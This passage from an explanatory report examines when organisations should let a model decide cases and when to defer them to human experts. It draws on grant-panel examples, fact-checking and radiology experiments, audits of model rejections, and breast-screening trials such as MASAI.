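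The study gives stronger evidence that recruiters overlooked good candidates than that exploration improves selection through learning. Over 16 months, the exploring algorithm's estimated hiring rate was slightly lower than the standard one's, and neither visibly improved. Both could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had also interviewed. If the exploring algorithm chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed 5 of them, it would receive only 5 results. In a simulation where applicants from one group steadily improved, the exploring algorithm detected the improvement much sooner, but nobody has tested it live at this company. Hiring is also the company's own judgment, and only 296 of the nearly 49,000 earlier applicants had performance ratings.

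Under a deferral policy, exploration requires funding some of the unusual applications sent to the panel. The panel's review gives the funder another opinion, but doesn't show how a project would turn out.

### Measuring the effect of deferring

Even with good labels, the whole system's accuracy doesn't show how much deferral contributed. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) analyze deferral like a treatment in a medical study. For each deferred case, the effect is the difference between the result of the expert's decision and the result the model would have produced.

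The accuracy gained by deferral is easy to calculate if the model can also run in the background on deferred cases. In the funder's first example, the panel made 50 errors on the 300 deferred applications, and the model would have made 87. Deferral therefore raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points on those applications and by 3.7 points over all 1,000. Researchers usually report only the overall gain, which depends on both the deferral rate and the panel's advantage over the model.

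The same calculation can be done separately for each group, which can show differences that an average over all patients would hide. Palomba and colleagues did this for a set of chest X-rays, with the model deciding 80% of cases. They found that deferral improved accuracy on men's deferred images by about 26 points. The improvement for women was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Sometimes the model's decisions on deferred cases are unavailable, for instance because its owner won't share them with an outside auditor. The auditor can then compare cases just either side of the threshold. Applications scoring 0.369 and 0.371 are almost the same, but under the funder's cost-based band the panel decides the first and the model the second. If accuracy jumps at the threshold, the change of decision-maker is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

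The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes abruptly at the same score. It would fail if the funder also gave every application above 0.37 a second round of checks. It measures the effect only at the threshold, so it gives no information about applications scoring 0.1, but it can show which way to move the threshold. If the panel does worse than the model there, the funder is deferring too much, and if the panel does much better, the funder is deferring too little (before counting the cost of reviews).

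In an artificial data set, Palomba and colleagues found that when the model decided 20% of cases, experts were about 36 points less accurate than the model at the threshold. When the model decided 60%, experts were about 49 points more accurate. The best split was between 20% and 60%. On four real data sets, most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from chance, partly because few test cases were near the threshold.

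Those data sets included a right answer for every case. A funder doesn't have that, but it can partly get around the problem at its upper threshold. Suppose 100 applications score just above 0.37. The model advances them all, and 37 prove deserving. Of 100 scoring just below, the panel advances 40, and 33 prove deserving. The two groups should be nearly alike, so about 37 of the second group deserved to advance, and the panel missed about 4 of them. With the costs used earlier, the panel's 4 misses, 7 false passes and 100 reviews come to 67, compared with 63 for advancing everyone, so the threshold is about right. But with so few applications, chance would typically change the estimate of 4 misses by about 7. The funder would need thousands of applications near the threshold for a reliable answer.

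This method fails at the lower threshold because the model rejects every application below it, so the funder learns nothing about how many of them deserved funding.

### Randomising cases or people

A funder could avoid the assumptions behind the threshold comparison by running a trial that randomly assigns each application either to the old process, in which the panel reads everything, or to the deferral policy. But the same panel members would work under both, and their experience of one could affect their judgments under the other.

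Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, analyse how trials of algorithmic advice can mislead when using the algorithm changes how people decide. Suppose doctors err on 20% of cases before they ever use a tool. After months of use, they err on 18% with the tool and, having lost some skill, on 23% without it. A trial that switches the tool on and off from case to case would compare 18% with 23% and show an improvement of 5 percentage points, but the improvement over never having had the tool is 2 points. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials, and only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

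One proposed design randomises people instead of cases. Some always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. Comparing these groups separates the effect of first use from the effects of habit and lost skill. The same reasoning should apply to deferral if panel members who see only difficult applications gradually change their standards. A funder with one panel has no comparison group, so this design suits large hospitals and call centres better.

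### After the model takes over

Before a deferral policy starts, the panel reads every application, so the funder can compare the panel with the model at any score. The hand-over problem is that once the model alone decides a range of scores, the panel stops judging applications in that range. The funder can still run the model on the panel's cases at almost no cost, but it would have to pay the panel to read the model's cases. Palomba and colleagues describe a hospital with the same problem. After a model takes over some diagnoses, the hospital can no longer directly compare the model with doctors on those patients.

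The old comparison goes out of date as applicants, fields and panel members change. Retraining can make matters worse. If the funder uses only the panel's recent decisions, it has no data on low-scoring applications. If it counts the model's own rejections as undeserving, the new training data will mark every one of those rejections as correct. Reweighting the panel's decisions can't fill the gap, because no low-scoring application had any chance of a human decision. If the funder has people check the applications its model would reject, as "la Caixa" does, it keeps collecting human judgments on them, but the checks take up readers' time.

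A cheaper solution is a random audit, in which experts read a random sample of the cases the model decides. Interviews already expose the weak applications that the model advances, so the funder mainly needs to audit the model's rejections.

Under the funder's original band, the model rejects 600 applications in each round, and 12 of those, or 2%, are deserving. If the model deteriorates and that share doubles to 4%, the funder loses 24 deserving applications each round. The table shows how well audits of different sizes would detect this change if auditors never made mistakes. The funder raises an alarm when auditors find at least the number of errors in the second column.

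| Rejections re-read | Errors that raise an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 2% | Chance of an alarm at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 37% |
| 200 | 8 | 5% | 55% |
| 400 | 13 | 6% | 81% |
| 800 | 23 | 6% | 96% |

An audit of 100 applications would therefore miss a doubling of the error rate more often than detect it. An audit of 400 would usually detect it, but that is more than the panel can read in one round. The funder could re-read 100 in each of four rounds and combine the results, but by the end the model could have rejected up to 48 more good applicants than expected.

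Auditors' mistakes matter a great deal when few of the rejected applications are deserving. An auditor with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 would advance 11.6% of the rejected applications if 2% were deserving and 13.2% if 4% were. Most of these would be undeserving applications the auditor had misjudged. Telling the two rates apart about as reliably as in the audit of 400 would take around 2,600 readings.

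The funder can avoid most of that work by interviewing the applicants the auditors would advance. If interviews reveal who is deserving, they eliminate the false alarms, and about 435 readings and 50 to 60 interviews are enough. Each deserving applicant found this way also gets a chance at a grant.

An overall error rate can still hide a higher rate in one group. If a tenth of the rejected applications come from small universities, an audit of 400 would include only about 40 of them. The expected number of errors among those 40 would be 0.8 at an error rate of 2% and 1.6 at 4%, which is too small a difference to tell the two rates apart reliably. The funder can sample more of these applications, then give each of them less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

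Auditors should not know which applications the model rejected, since that knowledge could make them look for reasons to agree or disagree. The funder can mix the audited applications with the deferred ones and ask the panel to judge them all in the same way. The panel then continues to see some low-scoring applications, so the funder can keep comparing the panel's judgments with the model's.

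## Should experts see the model's score, and how do they respond to it?

The panel in the earlier examples had a fixed accuracy, but real experts' accuracy depends on what they know about a case, including the model's score if they see it. An expert who sees a score of 0.95 might avoid rejecting a strong application by mistake, or might only skim it. The organisation therefore has to decide what to tell the experts about deferred cases, as well as which cases to defer.

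### Accuracy as a function of the score

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a working paper revised in August 2026, defines V(x) as the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing the model's estimate, x, of the probability that the case is positive. This one function covers every way people might respond to the estimate, such as ignoring it, trusting it too much or working less hard because of it.

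If the model decides the case alone, it picks the likelier answer. With calibrated scores, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If both errors count equally and reviews are free, the best policy is therefore to

*automate the case when V(x) is below the larger of x and 1 − x, and otherwise give it to a person.*

This is the same cost comparison as before, except that the expert's accuracy now depends on the score. A funder that pays for reviews would first subtract the cost of the review from V(x).

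If reviews were free, this rule would never bypass a perfectly rational expert. Such an expert can always copy the model's answer, and departs from it only when other information makes the opposite answer more likely, so V(x) can't fall below the model's own accuracy. Automation therefore reduces errors only if people use the score badly.

Suppose an expert's reading of an application is right 70% of the time, independently of the model. If the score is 0.9 and the expert's reading is negative, the application still has a 79% chance of deserving an interview, so a rational expert follows the model. An overconfident expert who believes their readings are right 95% of the time would put the chance at 32% and reject the application. That expert overrules the model in every disagreement unless the score is above 0.95 or below 0.05.

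| Score | Model alone | Rational expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| 0.97 | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Both experts improve on the model at 0.6. At 0.8 and 0.9, the rational expert does no better than the model and the overconfident one does worse, so the model should decide those cases without the overconfident expert.

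The shape of V also determines how much to tell people about the cases they receive. Suppose half the deferred cases score 0.4 and half score 0.6. People's accuracy is the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6) if they see the exact scores, and V(0.5) if they learn only that the average score is 0.5. When V is convex (curves upwards), showing exact scores is at least as good. But if people stop making an effort as soon as the score looks informative, V can curve downwards in the middle, and a vaguer signal may then work better.

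These calculations assume that a signal affects people's accuracy only through the probability they infer from it. Its wording must not matter, and a definite 0.5 must have the same effect as a signal that is equally likely to mean 0 or 1. If this holds, an organisation can measure V once, with scores visible, and predict the accuracy of any other policy. A hospital whose doctors already see a model's scores may have the data it needs, if it also knows the right answers.

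### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested this approach online in 2024. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, and about 65% were true. They could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer and saw the right answer after each statement. GPT-4o, then a leading language model, scored the statements without web access, and the researchers calibrated its scores against the known answers.

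In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the score. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% that GPT-4o would have achieved alone. When the score was 0.5, which is no better than a guess, people were right 62% of the time. But for statements scored below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by copying the model. The estimated V was also roughly convex. The best policy was therefore to automate those statements and give people the rest, along with the exact scores.

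In the second stage, 2,000 other people judged statements under five policies, with eight statements each per policy:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything and see no scores | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see exact scores | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Model decides confident cases, people see scores on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
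| Model decides confident cases, people see no scores on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest miss was for people deciding everything without scores, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the statements GPT-4o was confident about were also somewhat easier for people, which their assumption doesn't allow for. The close match in the last two rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants judged only the deferred statements under those policies and the researchers calculated the model's accuracy on the others from its calibrated scores.

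Automating the cases where the model was confident and showing people its scores on the rest was 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide every case with exact scores, and 1.6 points more accurate than the model alone. It also reduced the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20.

When people decided every statement, seeing the model's scores raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. A signal with only three levels worked as well as exact scores. Once the model decided the statements it was confident about, showing people the scores on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Those scores were between about 0.33 and 0.69, so they contained little information, and V was nearly flat over that range.

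Combining participants' stated probabilities with the model's scores would also have added little. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best formula for doing so would be right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for automating some cases and showing participants the scores on the rest.

The participants were members of the public who spent less than a minute on a typical statement and immediately learned whether they were right. A grant panel has more expertise, spends far longer on each case and gets almost no feedback. The funder can reuse the method, but it can't assume that its own band will also run from 0.33 to 0.69.

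### Too much trust in oneself, or too little in the model?

People who overrule a model too often may distrust the model or overrate their own information. Telling them how accurate the model is might help with the first problem but would do little for the second.

In the fact-checking experiment, overconfidence reduced accuracy far more than misweighting the score did. First-stage participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how participants combined their own information with the score, then calculated the effect of correcting each fault separately. Giving the score its proper weight would raise accuracy by only 0.1 points, while removing overconfidence would raise it by 1.7 and perfect reasoning by 2.2. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it assumes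 that all participants combined their information with the score in the same way.

An earlier experiment with professionals found the opposite. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays, with or without a model's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the right answer.

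A simple formula makes the two groups comparable:

*log-odds of the final judgment = b × log-odds of the score + c × log-odds of the person's own reading,*

where the odds are the probability of a positive divided by the probability of a negative. If the two sources are independent, b and c should both be 1. For the fact-checkers, b was 0.8 and c was 1.6. For the radiologists, b was 0.26 and c was 0.87. A radiologist would therefore treat a score of 0.8 as if it were about 0.59, while a fact-checker would treat it as about 0.75. A fact-checker whose own information justified 80% confidence would act as if it justified 90%.

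Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. The two experiments also used different tasks and models, so this is only a guess. A funder would have to measure how its own panel responds.

The radiologists also mistakenly treated the model's prediction as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow misleads both the model and the radiologist, the radiologist may take the matching prediction as confirmation and count the same evidence twice.

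In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, a model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The predictions improved accuracy when the model was confident and reduced it when the model was uncertain. This weighs against showing scores under a deferral policy, which sends the uncertain cases to experts. The researchers concluded that either a radiologist or the model should decide most cases alone, and that few cases should go to a radiologist who sees the predictions. Giving the radiologists clinical history did improve their accuracy, which suggests that they can contribute information the model lacks.

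### When less information works better

Showing scores can also make people work less. Fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when they saw a score of 1 than when they saw 0.5. On average, showing scores reduced time taken, clicks on a search link and reported use of outside sources by 9% to 11% each. The drop in effort reduced the accuracy of people's own information by an estimated 2.7 points on statements scoring below 0.25, but by an average of only 0.1 points over all statements.

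Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found a larger effect in a field experiment with recruiters, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). Agarwal and colleagues report that more precise assessments from the model reduced the recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and that overall accuracy was higher with a less precise model. V was probably not convex for those recruiters, so an exact score could be worse than a vague one.

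Showing experts a coarser score can also help by steering them towards the model's answer. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or deny real loan applications with known outcomes. Those who saw only whether the model's score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those who saw no score. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score.

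For example, a model might give a borrower a 60% chance of repaying, and a cautious loan officer who saw that figure would deny the loan. If the officer learns only that the score is above 50%, the borrower looks the same as others who score 80% or 90%, so the officer may approve the loan. This helps when approval is the right decision, but it also hides the difference between a marginal case and a clear one, which the officer could have used.

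The loan specialists had no useful information that the model lacked, so full automation would have done better than any of these signals. The fact-checkers did have such information, and for them three levels and exact scores worked equally well. Coarse recommendations therefore look most useful where a person must sign every decision but should usually follow the model, and the cases a funder sends to its panel do not fit that description well.

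*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) gives a theoretical reason not to expect too much from coarse signals. Careful presentation can do least to correct biased reasoning in the decisions where information would be most valuable to a rational person.

An organisation might instead exaggerate the scores to offset people's tendency to underuse them. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that fact-checkers would be 74.7% accurate if they took the exaggerated scores at face value. Once they learned to discount the scores, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unaltered scores. Exaggeration turns many different scores into 0 or 1, so people can no longer tell them apart.

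Coarse advice can also help people choose which cases to review closely. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) analyses a decision-maker who incurs a fixed cost to open a review. In that model, the best advice focuses on whether a review is worth opening and omits finer differences between scores. A programme officer who decides which applications need the full panel might therefore need only a short list of the doubtful ones.

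Hiding the score on deferred applications is a sensible default for a funder whose model already decides the clear cases. The fact-checkers did almost as well without the score, and the radiologists did better without it when the model was uncertain. Hiding scores also protects the random audits described earlier, because a panel that saw a score of 0.02 would know that the model had rejected the application. The funder can still give the panel facts that the model found, such as a similar project that failed, without revealing the score.

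### What happens when the model improves

A better model produces more scores near 0 and 1, so people can improve on it in fewer cases. Agarwal and colleagues estimated this effect by keeping their original V and replacing GPT-4o's scores on a random sample of 5,000 statements with scores from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which had web access.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
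| Model decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see scores | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best combination | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases people decide in the best combination | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would judge 139 out of 1,000 statements and prevent about 4 errors, which would improve accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points before rounding. With GPT-4o, they would judge 455 and prevent about 23 errors. Most of Sol's deferred statements had scores near the edges of the band, where people are hardly more accurate than the model.

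These figures leave out the cost of human time. If a review costs more than about 3% as much as an error, having people review all 139 statements would cost more than it saved. Reviewing only those in a narrower band around 0.5 could still be worthwhile.

The table also shows that, as models improve, people who see the scores and make every decision can end up doing worse than the model alone. With GPT-4o, they would do slightly better than the model, but with Sol they would make 34 more errors per 1,000 statements than the model because they would overrule it too often. An organisation that keeps people in charge of every decision may therefore gain less from a better model than one that lets the model settle clear cases.

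No participants worked with Sol's scores, so the estimates depend on V staying the same. They may therefore be too favorable to people. In the original experiment, people could search the web and GPT-4o could not, which presumably explains part of their advantage at 0.5. If Sol still can't settle a statement after its own search, an amateur with a search engine probably can't either, though specialists with private knowledge might keep a larger role.

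Errors in the reference answers also make the comparison less reliable. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the recorded answer, and found 12 of the recorded answers wrong or ambiguous. If the same proportion held for all its apparent errors, Sol's real error rate would be about 5% instead of 14%. Twenty statements are too few to rely on. But as models improve, a funder will need better reference answers to tell whether its panel still adds anything.

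### What changes when experts receive only the hard cases

Deferral changes the mix of cases that experts see, so their expectations should change too. In the funder's first example, 20% of all 1,000 applications deserve to go forward, but 34% of the 300 in the deferral band do. Suppose an application in that band contains evidence that is twice as likely to appear in a deserving application as in an undeserving one. A reader who assumes that 20% are deserving should estimate a 33% chance that this one is, while a reader who knows the true share should estimate 51%. A panel that keeps assuming 20% could therefore reject applications it ought to pass.

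Agarwal and colleagues calculated how much such a change could matter under a policy in which GPT-4o accepts every statement scoring above 0.58 as true and people judge the rest without scores. In their experiment, people who judged every statement without scores were right on 61.2% of those the policy would leave to people. The predicted figure is 65.3% if people know that the model has removed the statements most likely to be true. The experiment didn't test this policy, but the calculation shows that a panel's past accuracy on a type of case can be a poor guide to its accuracy after deferral begins.

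The researchers told the fact-checkers who saw no scores on deferred statements that 57% of those statements were true. A funder that hides scores should likewise tell its panel roughly what share of the deferred applications deserves to go forward, and update that figure whenever the band changes.

Telling people that a model has deferred a case, without revealing its prediction, could also improve their performance, according to a 2022 study by Bondi and colleagues cited in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026). Gao and colleagues propose deciding jointly what to show people and which cases to defer, since each choice affects the value of the other.

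A steady supply of difficult cases may also tire people. The drop in the radiologists' specificity during the morning suggests this, although they were reading an ordinary mix of mammograms. The fact-checkers became faster with practice and their accuracy changed little, but the typical first-stage participant finished in 44 minutes, so this is weak evidence about a panel that spends a whole day on borderline proposals. Before setting the deferral rate, the funder could give some readers a full session of borderline applications and check whether their accuracy drops.

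Removing the easy cases may also reduce the panel's workload by less than it reduces the number of applications. Suppose a clear application takes 30 minutes to read and a borderline one takes 50. If the model decides 700 clear applications and leaves 300 borderline ones to the panel, the panel has 70% fewer applications to read, but its workload falls by only 58%, from 600 hours to 250.

If the panel can't keep up, cases wait. Lykouris and Weng (2024) study this problem in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Platforms commonly use fixed thresholds to decide which posts to remove and which to send to human reviewers. Whether to remove a post and whether to send it for review are separate decisions, because the post must be either up or down while it waits. Leaving it up can let a harmful post spread, while taking it down can hide a harmless one until a reviewer restores it. Waiting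 also delays the reviewers' decisions that the model learns from.

Widening the deferral band slightly can multiply the delay when reviewers are near capacity. In the simplest textbook queue, with random arrivals and review times, the average time in days from deferral to decision is 1 divided by the difference between the number of cases reviewers can handle per day and the number that arrive. If reviewers can handle 10 a day, a case takes an average of half a day when 8 arrive, one day when 9 arrive and ten days when 9.9 arrive.

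Fixed thresholds don't account for this backlog, but the queue-aware rule of Saketos and colleagues does. Under that rule, once the queue is full, the model decides every new case, however uncertain its prediction. The rule doesn't allow for the possibility that reviewers may hurry and make more mistakes when work piles up. If they do, the organisation should narrow the band sooner than delays alone would justify.

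## What have deferral rules achieved in medical screening?

Breast screening is a good place to test deferral rules because programmes read very large numbers of scans, and cancer registries later record most of the cancers that readers missed. Selective labels are therefore less of a problem than they are for a funder. They still matter, because a slow-growing cancer that nobody notices can stay out of the records for years.

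### Double reading

In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, a practice known as double reading. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman gets the all-clear. If both see something suspicious, the programme recalls her, meaning it invites her back for more tests.

Programmes settle disagreements in different ways. In Germany, two radiologists read each scan independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator is used where necessary, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the Skåne region of Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, which makes the second opinion less independent and probably less valuable. Either radiologist can refer a difficult scan to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

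*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, it takes about 2,300 second readings to find one more cancer. Most of those readings are of healthy women, so a model that could identify the scans least likely to show cancer would save a lot of work. The rules researchers have tested differ mainly in whether the model can remove only the second reader or both.

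### Early tests on past scans

The first tests let the model decide many scans, but only retrospectively, so its decisions did not affect patients' care. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues tested a rule called decision referral on past scans from the German programme. The model decided the scans it was confident about, whether they looked normal or suspicious, and a radiologist decided the rest. In the version they highlight, the model decided 63% of the scans in the external test set without a human reader.

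The model alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the average radiologist. The model and radiologist together did better than either alone, at 89.8% and 94.4%. A model that is worse than radiologists overall can therefore improve results if it decides only the scans it classifies with high confidence. But the comparison was with one radiologist, and the German programme uses two.

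Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) compared their system, CoDoC, with full double reading in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. CoDoC is a post-hoc rule, and from an existing model it needs only the scores. To fit it, a hospital needs to know the model's score, the clinicians' decision and whether the patient had the disease for each past case.

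CoDoC uses these to estimate where deferral helps. Above the model's threshold, where the model would recall a woman, deferring helps healthy women whom the clinicians would clear and harms women whose cancer they would miss. Below the threshold, where the model would clear her, deferring helps women whose cancer the clinicians would catch and harms healthy women whom they would recall. The hospital chooses how much weight to give sensitivity relative to specificity, and CoDoC defers at every score where the weighted benefit exceeds the weighted harm.

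Cancers are rare, so a hospital may have only a few dozen to learn from, and many different deferral bands may fit them equally well. CoDoC deals with this by spreading the influence of each past case over neighbouring scores. Dvijotham and colleagues found that this worked better than simply searching for the best thresholds on a small American data set, but made almost no difference on large ones.

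Their main test used the scans of 25,856 women screened in England between 2012 and 2015, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

In the version that favoured specificity, human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per scan, so the model must have decided about two-thirds of the scans alone. Recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20% fewer.

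The version that favoured sensitivity found about half an additional cancer per 1,000 women, but its specificity was 1 percentage point lower than that of double reading, which meant about 10 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this specificity as "non-inferior", but they allowed a margin of 5 percentage points, so the extra false alarms are easy to overlook. A programme might accept 18 false alarms for each additional cancer, but it should make that choice deliberately.

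Although CoDoC had no information about age, it also deferred more scans from women over 70, for whom the model produced many false alarms. It recovered much of the lost accuracy in that group but did not beat the radiologist.

Like the retinopathy study, both tests replayed decisions doctors had already made, so they can't show how radiologists would read under deferral.

### Two systems that no deferral rule could improve

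Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from three tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where the task was to decide who needed a laboratory test. AI systems from five companies had scored the X-rays, and all five were more accurate than the radiologists.

With three of the systems, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points by deferring some X-rays to a radiologist, without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. The radiologist had to read X-rays for about one in every three or four patients. With the other two systems, which were the most accurate, CoDoC was no better than the AI alone.

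A deferral rule can fail because it was trained on too little data or had the wrong form, and a better rule might then succeed. To test for this, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed a rule up to ten separate deferral bands and trained it on the same cases they used to test it. Even this rule barely improved on the two systems, so no realistic rule based on the systems' scores could have done much better. The radiologists were not reliably better than the systems at the scores where the systems made mistakes.

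The test covers only rules based on the model's score. A rule that also used a patient's symptoms, or a radiologist who knew more about the patient, might help. The test is still useful to any organisation with suitable past data. If a rule can't outperform the model alone even when it is fitted to the outcomes it is tested on, collecting more data to fit a similar rule wastes money.

A model's average accuracy is not enough to decide whether to use deferral. All five systems were better than the radiologists, but three of them still benefited from deferral.

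### The Swedish trial

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), the model had much less authority, but it was tested on real patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

In the AI-supported group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. In earlier studies of the same version, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening were in scans that scored 10. The model's only independent decision was whether a scan needed a second reader, so it could not clear or recall anyone.

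Radiologists could also see the model's score for every scan. For scans scoring 8 to 10, the software marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to read the scan without the marks first. Under the trial's instructions, they were to recall women whose scores were in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports outcomes over the next two years. Its main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

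| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings, including those at consensus meetings, and screening found 29% more cancers in that group. The two groups had almost equal false alarms. The reduction in radiologists' time could be smaller than 44%, because the trial counted readings rather than time. The scans that no longer got a second reading were those least likely to show cancer, which may also be the quickest to read.

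### What non-inferiority means here

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so its main purpose was to show that the new method did not increase interval cancers by more than 20% compared with the old one. Lång and colleagues took the reduction in workload into account when they set that margin.

The interval cancer rate in the AI-supported group was 0.88 times the rate in the double-reading group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The method passed because the upper end of the interval was below the threshold of 1.20. Double reading would leave about 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women, and the result is compatible with AI-supported reading leaving anywhere from 62 fewer to 32 more.

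The trial therefore gives good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers, but it does not establish a decrease. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that AI support "reduces interval cancer diagnosis by 12%". That is the trial's best estimate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, gives the same figure and correctly calls it nonsignificant.

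Whether 20% was a reasonable margin depends partly on how many radiologists a programme has. A programme with plenty of radiologists might not accept any increase in missed cancers to reduce the number of readings. One with a severe shortage might accept an increase of more than 20% if the alternative were to screen women less often.

### Was it the triage or the advice?

The MASAI trial compared double reading with a package of changes that included fewer second readings, visible scores, marks on suspicious areas and an instruction to recall most women with the highest scores. The results cannot show how much each part contributed.

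Removing a second reader saves work but shouldn't in itself find more cancers. If double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, removing most second readings should have lowered detection slightly. Detection instead rose by 1.4 per 1,000. The triage rule therefore probably accounts for the saved work, and the advice probably accounts for most of the additional cancers.

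However, triage could also have helped radiologists find cancers. They read the high-scoring scans from a separate list, so they knew that cancers were much more common there and may have looked more carefully. A trial could separate these effects by adding a group in which the model determined the number of readers but radiologists saw no scores or marks.

Until someone runs such a trial, a hospital that copies only the triage rule can't expect to find 29% more cancers. MASAI is also consistent with the earlier experiment showing that a model's predictions don't always improve radiologists' accuracy. In that experiment, radiologists read chest X-rays and saw the model's probabilities, whereas the Swedish radiologists also saw marks showing where to look.

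The same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups, and each rolled a die before every session to decide which group to read. This prevented one group from getting the better radiologists. But regular use of the model may have changed how the radiologists read without it, a risk Wang and Baiocchi warn about in such designs.

### Other ways of using a model as a reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study, two radiologists and a model read each scan independently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) explains that a high score from the model sent the scan to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The model could not clear or recall anyone, and this arrangement gave better results than double reading.

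AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that in that study the model performed about as well as double reading, both with one radiologist and alone. Radiologists also read every scan in the study, so the result for the model alone isn't evidence from a service that runs without them.

Larger studies in ordinary practice also look favourable. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports these figures:

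| | Cancers found per 1,000 screens, without AI | With AI | Other results with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (463,094 women) | 5.7 | 6.7 | Recalls stable, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 |
| Denmark | 7.0 | 8.2 | Recalls down 20.5%, reading workload down 33.5% |

Neither study randomised women, so differences in the women, the machines or the radiologists could explain part of the improvement. Still, the results make it less likely that the Swedish gains were specific to one hospital.

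### Leaving low-risk scans unread

The MASAI trial removed only the second reader from low-risk scans. Removing the first reader as well would save far more work and turn triage into full deferral, because the model would clear some women without a human reading their scans.

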